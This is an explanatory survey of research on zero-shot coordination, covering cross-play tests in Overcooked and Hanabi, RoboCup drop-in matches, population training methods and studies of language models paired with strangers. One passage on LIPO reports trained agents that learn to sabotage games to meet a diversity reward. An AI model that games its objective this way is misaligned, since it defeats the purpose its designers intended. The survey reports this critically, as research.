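A low cross-play score can have causes other than clashing conventions. An agent may have trained badly, or its partner may have led it into a situation it never met in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second problem with a variant of Cat and Dog. Alice presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob could therefore guess correctly with any partner, but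 self-play agents still fail with strangers because each Bob has learned the meaning of only the bulbs that his own Alice lit.

Gessler and colleagues suspected that Overcooked had the same problem. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in each of the five original kitchens. Then they trained ten more that also played only with copies of themselves, but started their practice games from situations that had come up when different agents in the group played together.

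| Kitchen | Ordinary training: copy / stranger | Added situations: copy / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, practice in a wider range of situations greatly raised scores with strangers, although no two different agents ever trained together. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is not a suitable test of coordination with strangers. That seems right for most of the kitchens, though Coordination Ring still has a gap of 71 points. A method may also do well in the old kitchens just because its agents cope better with odd situations. However, the experiment doesn't show how to prepare agents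 for strangers, because the added situations came from the same group of partners that the agents later met.

In the redesigned game, OvercookedV2, cooks see only what is near them, and the recipe changes. In some kitchens, one cook can see the recipe and press a button, for a penalty, to show it to the other. Other kitchens have no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. A third kind has neither a button nor feedback, so the cook who doesn't know the recipe has to infer it from the ingredients the partner picks.

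Cooks trained by self-play developed codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. In the simpler kitchen with a button, they scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with strangers. The score could fall below zero because wrong deliveries lose points. Practice in added situations raised the score with strangers only to −17, and Other-Play raised it to 4. The conventions do clash in this kitchen, and wider practice alone doesn't fix that.

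### Making separate runs agree

Some failures depend on how the game is presented to the agent. Most Hanabi agents read the position as a long string of bits and choose from a fixed list of moves. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) introduces R3D2, an agent that reads a description of the position in English and rates each legal move from its wording. This lets one network play games with two to five players.

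R3D2 trains only by self-play, yet in two-player games, agents from separate training runs score about as well together as each does with a copy of itself. Sudhakar and colleagues report that no earlier self-play agent had done this in Hanabi. With three to five players, agents trained for a single table size still averaged above 15. Swapping two colours changes only a few words in the text description of the game, so the network receives similar input for equivalent positions without anyone deliberately shuffling the colours. Using text was not enough by itself, since a version that read text but kept the fixed list of moves did worse with strangers.

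R3D2 also played better with off-belief agents than the other methods did. But Sudhakar and colleagues trained only three runs of each method. The R3D2 runs all started from the same small pretrained language model, which may have pushed them towards the same conventions.

In theory, a large bonus for acting unpredictably makes separate training runs agree, but tests of it have had mixed results. When Forkel and colleagues tried the bonus in Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between the scores of copies and strangers closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play. Benintendi and colleagues tested the method in three other games in 2026. In their game of picking the same card out of five, the gap stayed open even with the bonus setting at 100,000. In a foraging game, the two scores came close but did not meet. In OvercookedV2, strangers matched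 copies only after the copies' score had dropped substantially.

Most of these tests pair runs of the same program that differ only in their random numbers. Two companies would also write the program differently. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how robust zero-shot methods are to such differences in implementation.

### Mixed teams of robots

Robot soccer offers partners whose software comes from different groups. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged AI researchers to build an agent that could work well with previously unknown teammates. They proposed a test that replaces one randomly chosen member of a competent team with the agent under study, then puts a rival agent in the same place. After many such swaps, the better teammate is the one whose teams scored more. They also suggested trying this in pick-up games at RoboCup,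 the annual robot soccer competition.

RoboCup began such games in 2013. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes the first three years, in which the number of entrants grew from 6 to 27. Everyone used the same model of humanoid robot, so only the software differed. Each side had five robots, ideally from five organisations, and the organisers announced the line-ups shortly before the match to prevent planning. Robots could send one another standard messages giving their position, where they saw the ball and what role they intended to play.

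A weak robot can end up on a winning side, so the organisers combined match results with marks from human judges. The judges rewarded passing and good positioning, and took off points for pushing a teammate.

Robots that did well with their usual teammates often did much worse with strangers. The correlation between a team's rank in the main tournament and its rank in the drop-in event, where robots played with strangers, was only 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015. In both years, the same Australian team won the main tournament and came ninth in the drop-in event. Many robots ignored the messages they received, because a robot that has lost track of its own position sends wrong information. The German team B-Human had its robot compare each teammate's reports of the ball with what it saw, and trust the teammate after several reports matched. B-Human won the drop-in event twice and then came second.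 Still, a robot that ignored all messages and just looked for the ball and kicked it came fifth in 2015.

In 2014, the five best drop-in robots played together against the champions of the main competition and lost 4–2, a respectable result against a team that had conceded only one goal in seven tournament matches. A similar drop-in team lost 5–0 the next year. Several of its robots went for the ball at once, and none consistently held a position away from it. Genter and colleagues suggest that programmers had focused so much on guarding against poor teammates that the robots couldn't adjust to good ones. Two matches can't settle that, and the robots are a decade old, but caution towards strangers clearly has drawbacks.

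### Training against a varied population

Designers can also prepare an agent for strangers by giving it many different partners in training. Fictitious Co-Play, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, does this in three steps:

1. Train several agents separately by self-play.
2. Save copies of each at different stages of training, so that the collection includes both beginners and experts.
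3. Train a new agent with partners drawn from this collection, which no longer changes.

The new agent is called a *best response* to the population, P:

π\* = argmax over π of E<sub>π′∼P</sub> [ *J*(π, π′) ]

Population training looks for the policy with the highest average score over all the partners π′ in P. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), which tests this method in Hanabi, also lists arrangements in which the partners keep learning alongside the main agent. These partners may become less like strangers, because they can adjust to the agent they are supposed to test.

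Lucas and Allen point out that Fictitious Co-Play does not ensure that the partners differ from one another, so every run might settle on the same convention. Other methods therefore train the partners to be different. One of them, LIPO, rewards agents for scoring well with their own partner and badly with the rest of the population. However, the easiest way for an agent to score badly with the others is to sabotage the game.

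Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show this with a small cooperative game. One player chooses A or B. The partner can always choose E, which scores −1 whatever the first player does. A partner rewarded for causing failure will choose E every time, and the first player learns nothing from it. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require each agent's behaviour to be the best reply to *some* possible partner, which excludes E. Against a player who chooses A, the partner now chooses D, which would have been the right reply to B. The first player can learn from this failure and ends up mixing A and B evenly, which guarantees an average score of at least 0.5 with any partner that meets the requirement.

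To apply this in larger games, Lauffer and colleagues give each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent tries only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator aims to make the agents it shapes incompatible with one another, and the designers discard it after training.

Training with a varied population may still not prepare an agent for every partner. Li and colleagues warn that an agent trained for a high average score can fail with particular members of the population. In OvercookedV2, Fictitious Co-Play's average scores with strangers were positive in all six new kitchens, but they ranged only from 1 to 46. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population, so a larger one might do better.

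Population training also tends to produce followers. Every self-play partner has a fixed convention, so the new agent always does best by working out that convention and following it. It never meets a partner who would have switched to a better one. If a person starts with a poor routine merely because it came to mind first, the agent will stick to that routine.

### ConventionPlay: when to lead and when to follow

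Leading a teammate is an old idea in ad hoc teamwork. In 2010, Stone and colleagues described a game in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling levers. The teacher knows the rewards from every lever, while the learner can reach only the worse ones and repeats whichever has given the best rewards so far. The teacher may do better overall by giving up some reward to show the learner a good lever. *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) later studied other cases in which the better-informed partner tries to influence the other.

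Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train an agent that has to find out for itself whether its partner can be led. The training works like this:

1. **Find the conventions.** Train a population by self-play and compute its cross-play matrix, *X*. Treat each row as a description of one agent, and group the agents whose rows are similar. In the Cat and Dog table above, this would put A with B and C with D. The designers have to choose the number of groups.
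2. **Make partners with limited abilities.** For each new partner, pick a random set of conventions, with more than one but not all of them. Train the partner as a best response to agents that follow those conventions.
3. **Train the final agent.** Pair it with both the original fixed partners and the new limited ones, without saying which is which.

Sriraman and colleagues also tried approximating the matrix as *X* ≈ *ZWZ*ᵀ, where *Z* shows how strongly each agent belongs to each convention and *W* shows each convention's payoff. Grouping the rows usually worked better with adaptable partners when some conventions had higher payoffs than others.

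The final agent learns to test its partner by trying a convention that gives a higher reward than the partner's current one. If the partner follows, they both keep the new convention; otherwise, the agent adopts the partner's. The agent does this within one episode and without changes to its network, relying only on its memory of what the partner has done so far.

The tests used three tasks. In the matching game, the partners choose actions at the same time over twenty rounds and score when they match. In the meeting task, they have to go to the same landmark out of six. In the assembly task, they use a sequence of tools to build one of five possible end products. The table gives normalised scores for the versions in which every convention has a different value. "Best earlier" is the highest score among seven comparison agents, including Fictitious Co-Play.

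| Task | Fixed partners: best earlier / ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best earlier / ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 37.4 / 36.6 | 48.1 / 52.6 |
| Meeting task | 56.5 / 60.6 | 53.7 / 66.1 |
| Assembly task | 44.3 / 44.7 | 14.5 / 53.7 |

The largest gain came in the assembly task, where the earlier agents often got stuck with adaptable partners because each waited for the other to commit. ConventionPlay broke the deadlock by committing first.

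The same kind of procedure produced both the adaptable partners in the table and the training partners, so these results may overstate how well the method works. But the method also kept its advantage with test partners that Sriraman and colleagues wrote by hand, including one that copies the agent's last action only if that action belongs to its limited set.

Probing lowers performance when the partner can't change. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss at 0–5%, but in a version of the assembly task where only some conventions were better than others, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 and the best earlier agent scored 81.3. When a partner in the matching game was committed to the worst option, most earlier agents adopted that option within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six.

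Six rounds out of twenty is a long time for an agent to be unpredictable. A human partner who didn't know about the probing might think the agent was broken, or might start adapting to a probe just as the agent gave it up. The method would need a less disruptive or clearer way to suggest a change before it could be much use at a road junction, where one failed probe could cause a collision.

### Adapting over a few encounters

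People often get better at working together over several games. In few-shot coordination, an agent gets a small number of games to adapt to a new partner. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in Hanabi, and Sudhakar and colleagues argue that it is more realistic than requiring success in the first game.

An agent can adapt to a new partner by training further with them, which changes its network, or by using its memory of the interaction so far. Human partners are unlikely to have the patience for much retraining. Sriraman and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Ni and colleagues that avoids retraining. It trains several specialists in advance and chooses among them during play, based on what the partner seems to be doing.

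The OvercookedV2 kitchens with delivery feedback show how hard it is to form a convention from scratch. Two strangers could try a signal, see whether the delivery was right, and keep the signal if it worked. In the simpler of these kitchens, self-play agents scored an average of 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with strangers. Agents trained with Other-Play averaged −3 with strangers, and those trained with Fictitious Co-Play averaged 6.

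These agents had memory. But a self-play agent already shares a code with its partner by the end of training, so it gains little by learning from misunderstandings. ConventionPlay gives its agent practice at adapting, but only among conventions the population has already discovered.

### What machine partners leave out

A cross-play matrix contains only the conventions of the agents in it, so clustering cannot find a human habit that no training run produced. The share of agents following each convention can also differ from the share of people who do. Sriraman and colleagues found that giving each convention equal weight in training, however many agents followed it, improved scores by up to 40% in a version of the matching game. However, they tested this with partners spread evenly over the conventions, and real partners may nearly all follow the same one.

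The scores also don't measure whether anyone could predict what the agent would do. Machine partners never lose patience, and most don't change their habits when an agent confuses them. Lucas and Allen cite an experiment in which human Hanabi players strongly disliked an agent with excellent scores in same-method cross-play and preferred one that hadn't been designed for such tests.

A few minutes of human play can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in an agent's score. Gessler and colleagues tried some publicly available Overcooked agents in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, where even ordinary self-play agents play well with strangers. When a human player left plates on several counters, the agents stopped making useful progress. Some stood still in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down.

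## Tests of language models paired with strangers

The agents in the cross-play tests learned one game from scratch, so all their conventions came from that training. A large language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and it can play a new game from a description of the rules, without practice. In 2026, Hayler and colleagues published the first systematic study of zero-shot coordination between such models. They tested text agents, which read the current situation and choose a move, and code agents, which read the rules once and write a program that plays the whole game.

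The text description of a game names everything in it, while the theory of zero-shot coordination leaves out names. In a lever game, two language models that read the same description can both pull lever 3, the first lever in the list, or the one with a red arrow on it. Any of these could be a focal point, but each model still has to predict which one its partner will choose.

### What models find obvious

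In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 multiple-choice questions from a 2010 experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They told the models to pick any answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to try to match someone else's answer. The main comparison used seven open-weight models: three Llama 3 versions and two Qwen 2 versions from 2024, and GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B from 2025.

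The score is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group gave the same answer:

CI = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the size of the group and *m*ⱼ is the number who chose option *j*. In Schelling's coin test, where 31 of 44 people said heads, the score is (31 × 30 + 13 × 12) / (44 × 43), or 0.57.

When asked only to pick an option, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When asked to match, they did as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured options in the middle while people used a wider range of cues. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their score to the human level or above. Extra reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled.

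This score measures agreement within a group, so models could beat people by agreeing on answers that few people would give. In a second test, Aharon and colleagues paired the models' decisions with those that university students had made in an earlier study. In the game, two players each decide, without talking, who should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gains the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B avoided disputes about as well as a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearest player.

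### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues wanted games simple enough that they could tell why a pair had failed. Their code agents were Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, all from late 2025. The researchers told the models in the prompt that their programs would play with independently written ones and that the goal was to score well in those pairings. The table gives average scores, and each game uses a different scale.

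| Game | What the partners have to do | One program plays both parts | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Avoid a signal whose meaning they don't share | 9.8 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Build up a code over ten rounds | 96.3 | 25.5 |
| The same, with permuted signals | Build a code when the sender can't see which signal a button shows | 73.4 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Find the one code that earns the maximum | 9.5 | 6.5 |
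| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Choose between two equally good codes and a safe option | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Brittle Bridge | Decide who crosses first | −184.6 | −146.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Decide who gives way | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | Find the same high-paying cell in a large grid | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Permuted Levers | Settle on one lever over ten rounds, with differently numbered levers | 4.6 | 5.5 |

In Cat and Dog, removing the barrier guarantees a score of 5, and programs from different models gave up more than 5 points by signalling instead. Gemini 3 Pro's programs all used the same signalling code and scored 10 with one another, but they averaged −1.6 with programs from other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had no consistent code. Its programs averaged 9.2 when each played both parts and −7.5 when paired with other programs by the same model.

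The Narrow Tunnel game is based on a real incident in which two Waymo cars hesitated at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Claude's programs needed only five turns when one program controlled both sides. When two different programs by Claude played each other, the average score fell to −68. In one run, the model decided that the player going right should wait and called this a natural convention. The opposite rule would be just as natural, and pairing programs that follow opposite rules would leave both players waiting or both pushing forward.

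In Brittle Bridge, the bridge collapses if both players stay on it too long, which brings a 1,000-point penalty. The programs that Claude and DeepSeek wrote often broke the bridge even when they controlled both players, so being paired with strangers isn't the main reason for the low scores.

Text agents cost more to run, so Hayler and colleagues tested only Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 on all nine games, pairing each model with a copy of itself. Both models still had high failure rates in every game except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. Self-play doesn't guarantee that a language model will agree with its copy, because the two share a network but reason separately and may settle on different answers.

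### Two natural codes

One Cat and Dog game shows how the text agents go wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote of the two possible codes that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It noted that removing the barrier would safely earn 5 points. Then it reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat, and that a rational partner would also want the 10 points. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, saw that the light was on and decided that it naturally meant dog, because a light is an active warning. It didn't consider declining to guess, and the pair lost 10 points.

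Both explanations are plausible, which is a problem because a focal point has to be more obvious than the alternatives. A fluent model can find a reason for almost any choice. Gemini had correctly identified the choice as arbitrary, but its further reasoning led it to reject that conclusion.

Hayler and colleagues tested how firm these habits were by putting each model in the same position 100 times, then changing the wording but not the rules or payoffs. When they replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", the GPT models removed the barrier more often. Qwen3-14B, a small model from 2025 that had almost always removed it, did so less often and sometimes ended the game instead. Translating the description into German strengthened this shift.

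Many code agents matched things in alphabetical order, which can also give different results in German. In English, cat comes before dog and off before on, but in German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Two programs that both sort alphabetically could therefore end up with opposite codes if they had read the rules in different languages. The programs didn't always agree in English either, because some put "on" first and others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1.

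In another variation, each model was told that its partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of the natural code should be able to use it and score 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It also turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information about the animal.

Alice's main task is to predict how Bob will interpret the light, and separate evidence shows that this kind of prediction is difficult for models. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 in teams of five copies of the same model. Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret the hint, and the receiver wrote down its actual interpretation. Another language model then judged how well the interpretation matched the reason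 and how well the prediction matched the interpretation. All 14 models were better at interpreting hints than at predicting interpretations. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 87 out of 100 for interpreting and 68 for predicting.

### When words help

Wording can also help strangers do better than they would with Other-Play or off-belief learning. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player can signal a card numbered 1 or 2 by playing A or C. Either action could stand for either card equally well, so a method that ignores names takes the safe option, worth 8 out of 10. Most of the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.5.

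In the original Tiny Hanabi, only one code earns the maximum score, and it matches A with 2 and C with 1. Some models used it while others stuck to alphabetical order, and the average score between models fell to 6.5. In a similar test, one lever had a reward of 1.01 and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the one with the higher reward, although either rule would have worked if every model had used it.

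Ad-Hoc Conventions reports an even worse clash. Alice had to tell Bob whether the correct lever was blue or red by showing a square or a circle. Grok 4.1 Fast matched colors to shapes in the order the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro matched them in alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 had Alice show a square if the correct lever was the same as last time and a circle if it had changed.

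Text agents did much better when the words resembled ordinary communication. In the Hint-Guess game, one player shows a card to help the other identify a target card. Sometimes no available card resembles the target, and the best hint is one that clearly doesn't fit the alternatives either. People reason this way when they take an unfamiliar word to mean the one object whose name they don't know. In nearly every trial, Grok 4.1 Fast and three models from early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) gave the hint expected of a person, though Grok missed it in a quarter of the hardest cases. The code agents mostly ignored the cards' features and relied on sorting or position.

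Knowing a human convention doesn't help if only one partner applies it. Many human Hanabi players follow the "Good Touch Principle", which says to hint only cards that the team will eventually play. In a small version of Hanabi with one life, Gemini 3 Pro pointed out a playable red 1 with the hint "1", which also touched a useless yellow 1. GPT-5.2 assumed that both cards were playable, played the older one, and lost the game with a score of 0. GPT-5.2 was behaving more like an experienced human player than Gemini 3 Pro, which had broken the convention.

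### Newer models and longer reasoning

More capable models have not consistently done better when paired with strangers. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, both small models from 2025, found the best strategy in Cat and Dog, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking signalled arbitrarily. GPT-5 mini, also from 2025, averaged 3.2 with little reasoning and 0.9 with a lot, because longer reasoning more often led it to assume that its partner shared its code.

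In an appendix, Hayler and colleagues report how often each of three newer models from 2026 removed the barrier when playing Alice at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Reasoning helped all three models, and it helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Signalling would also be reasonable if these models shared a code. The appendix doesn't rule this out, because it records Alice's choices without pairing her with a Bob. In a separate trial, Grok 4.5 played both parts and averaged 0 over five games, which suggests that it had no reliable code.

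Comparable tests of newer models are hard to find. These three models behaved so differently that guessing newer models' results from their general ability would be unwise.

### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general advice and put it in every agent's prompt. They call this a *coordination-friendly definition*. Their first version told agents to reject any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. The agent had to check whether an equivalent signalling code would work just as well, and whether the two players could swap roles. This is close to Other-Play written in plain English, except that the model has to find the symmetries itself.

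The table shows how the text affected pairs of text agents from the same model. Each cell gives the average score, with the share of failed games in brackets.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: without / with | GPT-5.2: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.8 (53%) / 5.0 (0%) | 4.5 (9%) / 5.0 (0%) |
| Matrix Game | 0.62 (34%) / 0.97 (3%) | 0.78 (22%) / 0.84 (16%) |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.8 (4%) / 50.0 (0%) | 82.7 (16%) / 50.0 (0%) |
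| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 (14%) / −15.9 (30%) | −13.0 (10%) / −13.7 (10%) |

With the text, models solved Cat and Dog completely. It also worked when Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played each other, with a score of 5 in every pairing. Worked examples from three other games were much less reliable than the text.

Ad-Hoc Conventions shows a drawback of the text. Over ten rounds, two agents can earn up to 100 points by trying a signal, seeing whether it worked and keeping it if it did. Agents with the text never tried a signal and instead revealed the answer in every round, for 5 points each time. This removed a 4% risk of failure for Grok 4.1 Fast but cut its score by almost half. In Brittle Bridge, the text stopped Grok's agents from breaking the bridge, but they then waited for each other to go first.

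Programs improved less, and sometimes got worse. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the average score when different models were paired dropped from 9.5 to 7.1 because the text discouraged a code that nearly all of them had shared.

Hayler and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 write and revise principles, keeping those that helped separately written programs work together in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The selected text was about a third as long as the first version. Its advice was to prefer actions that would make sense if the partner interpreted the situation in any of several plausible ways. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent more than the first version had, but neither text raised scores in the small Hanabi game.

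A shared text also works only if both partners have it. Developers could agree on one for their agents, but a person paired with such an agent won't have read it. An agent that always reveals the answer would probably be easy for that person to predict, but they might wonder why it never learns to signal.

### Seventeen models in Hanabi

A larger Hanabi benchmark seems to contradict this picture. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models, mostly from the first half of 2025. They included OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Mistral Medium 3 and several Qwen3 models. Teams of two to five copies played ten games at each team size, with one of three kinds of prompt:

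- **Watson** gave the visible state of the game and what the hints had directly said.
- **Sherlock** added a list of each card's remaining possibilities, worked out by the game software, along with strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities.
- **Mycroft** withheld the software's deductions and had each agent keep its own notes from turn to turn.

The best reasoning models averaged roughly 15 to 18 points out of 25, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. Most models that answered without extended reasoning stayed below 10. o3 scored only 1.2 points lower with the Mycroft prompt than with the Sherlock prompt, but o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower because they couldn't reliably track the cards.

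Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini into teams otherwise made up of o4-mini, using the Mycroft prompt. The mixed teams scored between the averages for teams of Grok-3-mini alone (14.9) and o4-mini alone (11.3). This is encouraging because Hanabi agents trained in different runs often score far below either agent's self-play score when paired.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Ramesh and colleagues let a team that ran out of lives keep its points, while Hayler and colleagues gave such a team 0. If a mixed team finishes two games with 15 points each and loses its last life in a third with 12 points, it averages 14 under the first rule and 10 under the second. Counting partial scores can therefore hide the misunderstandings that show up in the small games.

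The partners in the larger benchmark also had more in common. They kept their notes in the same format and received the same prompt, which independently developed agents wouldn't necessarily share. Hanabi is also a well-known game, and both models may have read strategy guides for it, while Cat and Dog has no human tradition to draw on. Hayler and colleagues also object that the benchmark's best scores depended on deductions supplied by the software. That is fair for the Sherlock scores, but it can't explain the results of the mixed teams, which had to make their own deductions.

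I think the most likely explanation is that these models had few private conventions that could conflict. An agent can earn a fair number of points in Hanabi by playing cards that hints have fully identified, and any partner can give such hints. A self-play agent that scores 24 with its copy earns many of those points through a shared code and loses them with a stranger. Two models that score 11 and 15 may have far fewer such points to lose. In Cat and Dog, by contrast, a signal without a shared code is worth nothing on average.

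The mixed result also rests on a single pair of models, one clearly stronger than the other. It shows that language models' performance doesn't have to collapse when they are paired with a stranger, but it doesn't show how well two models with different, well-developed conventions would work together.

### A partner that reads intentions

Another trial shows whether language models use the implied meaning of hints. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) paired five language-model set-ups with a version of Full, a rule-based Hanabi agent from 2017. Full chooses hints by the action it wants its partner to take, and interprets its partner's hints the same way. The five set-ups were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini with and without written reasoning, and Qwen3.6-A3B with and without written reasoning. All three models are from 2026. Each pairing played 50 games.

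The table gives the convention gap, or how much less often cards failed than literal information predicted.

| Language model | Gap on Full's plays (points) | Gap on the model's plays (points) | Model's plays that were literally certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +24.7 | +1.3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +29.8 | −1.4 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | +37.8 | −0.2 | 97% |
| Qwen3.6-A3B | +11.8 | +5.8 | 82% |
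| Qwen3.6-A3B, with reasoning | +13.0 | +1.9 | 86% |

When Full partnered with GPT-5.4, 19% of the cards Full played failed, compared with the 43% expected from the literal evidence alone. The model's choice of hints evidently gave Full more information than their literal content, perhaps because the model tended to point to playable cards.

The language models showed almost no sign of using what their partner's hints implied. GPT-5.4 played 158 cards in 50 games, compared with Full's 391, and nearly all of those 158 were certain to be playable. A player that takes no risks has a gap of about zero between its predicted and actual failure rates, whatever its partner's hints imply, so this isn't evidence that GPT-5.4 misunderstood them. Only GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning made many uncertain plays. Those 56 plays failed 77% of the time, close to the 72% predicted from the hints' literal content,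 so it shows no sign of having used the implied meanings.

GPT-5.4 may be fairly easy to predict, since it plays a card when it is sure. But a human partner who expects a well-timed hint to be enough would have to give more hints than usual.

The trial has several weaknesses. Most games stopped after 30 rounds with cards left in the deck, and nobody checked the new version of Full against the original. Each model also carried notes from one game to the next, so the 50 games in a pairing amount to one long run.

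### Letting the partners talk

Outside card games, language models can usually just agree on a convention. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents half of a small maze each. The agents could talk freely, but both had to approve every move. Most of the 32 models tested could solve at least part of a maze alone, even when they received it as two half-maps, but nearly all did worse when they worked with a copy of themselves.

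Two copies of Grok-3 failed because one wrote positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). Neither detected the mismatch because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), look the same in both systems. Both orders are common in human text, and training on that text does not show a model which one its partner is using.

Stronger models often avoided this by establishing at the start how they would refer to positions. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates, giving the starting position and asking for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini explained the symbols on the map but not how it would refer to positions. Davidson and colleagues found that much of the loss disappeared when a stronger model wrote the first few messages and a weaker one then took over.

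*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) separates the difficulty of combining two partial descriptions from the difficulty of working with a partner. Across 11 models, working with a partner accounted for 80–86% of the total loss, and changing the prompt recovered a substantial part of it.

Talking doesn't help if an agent fails to act on what it learns. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes a "belief-action gap", in which an agent correctly works out its teammate's role but keeps following a plan that no longer fits. A human teammate sees only the action, so they couldn't tell this apart from a failure to understand.

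## Laboratory studies of how fast conventions form

Language models and game-trained agents often fail to coordinate with a stranger at the first meeting, but a partner that needed only a few meetings to learn a convention might still become predictable soon enough to be useful. Social scientists have measured how many meetings people need, and researchers have since run similar experiments on language models.

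### The naming game

Most of these experiments use the naming game, in which a group has to settle on a name for something without a leader or a vote. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the standard computer model, which works like this:

1. Every agent starts with an empty list of names.
2. The program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer.
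3. The speaker sends a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
4. If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it to its list.
5. The program picks another pair, and so on until everyone has the same single name.

Each success eliminates some competing names, so a name that gets slightly ahead comes up in more encounters and eventually replaces the others.

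Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran a naming game with people. In each round, two partners looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They then saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners. Players didn't know how many others there were, and they weren't offered a reward for agreeing as a group.

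In groups of 24 where any two players could be paired, one name had spread to over 60% of players by round 12 and to everyone between rounds 20 and 22. Each player therefore needed about twenty encounters to form a convention, even though players could type any name they liked. Groups of 48 also agreed every time.

When each player could meet only the same four neighbours, players began matching sooner, and in some groups they matched half the time by round 4. But different clusters of players then kept using different names, which stalled agreement across the group. After 25 rounds, players still matched no more than 75% of the time, and on average only a third of the group had adopted the most popular name.

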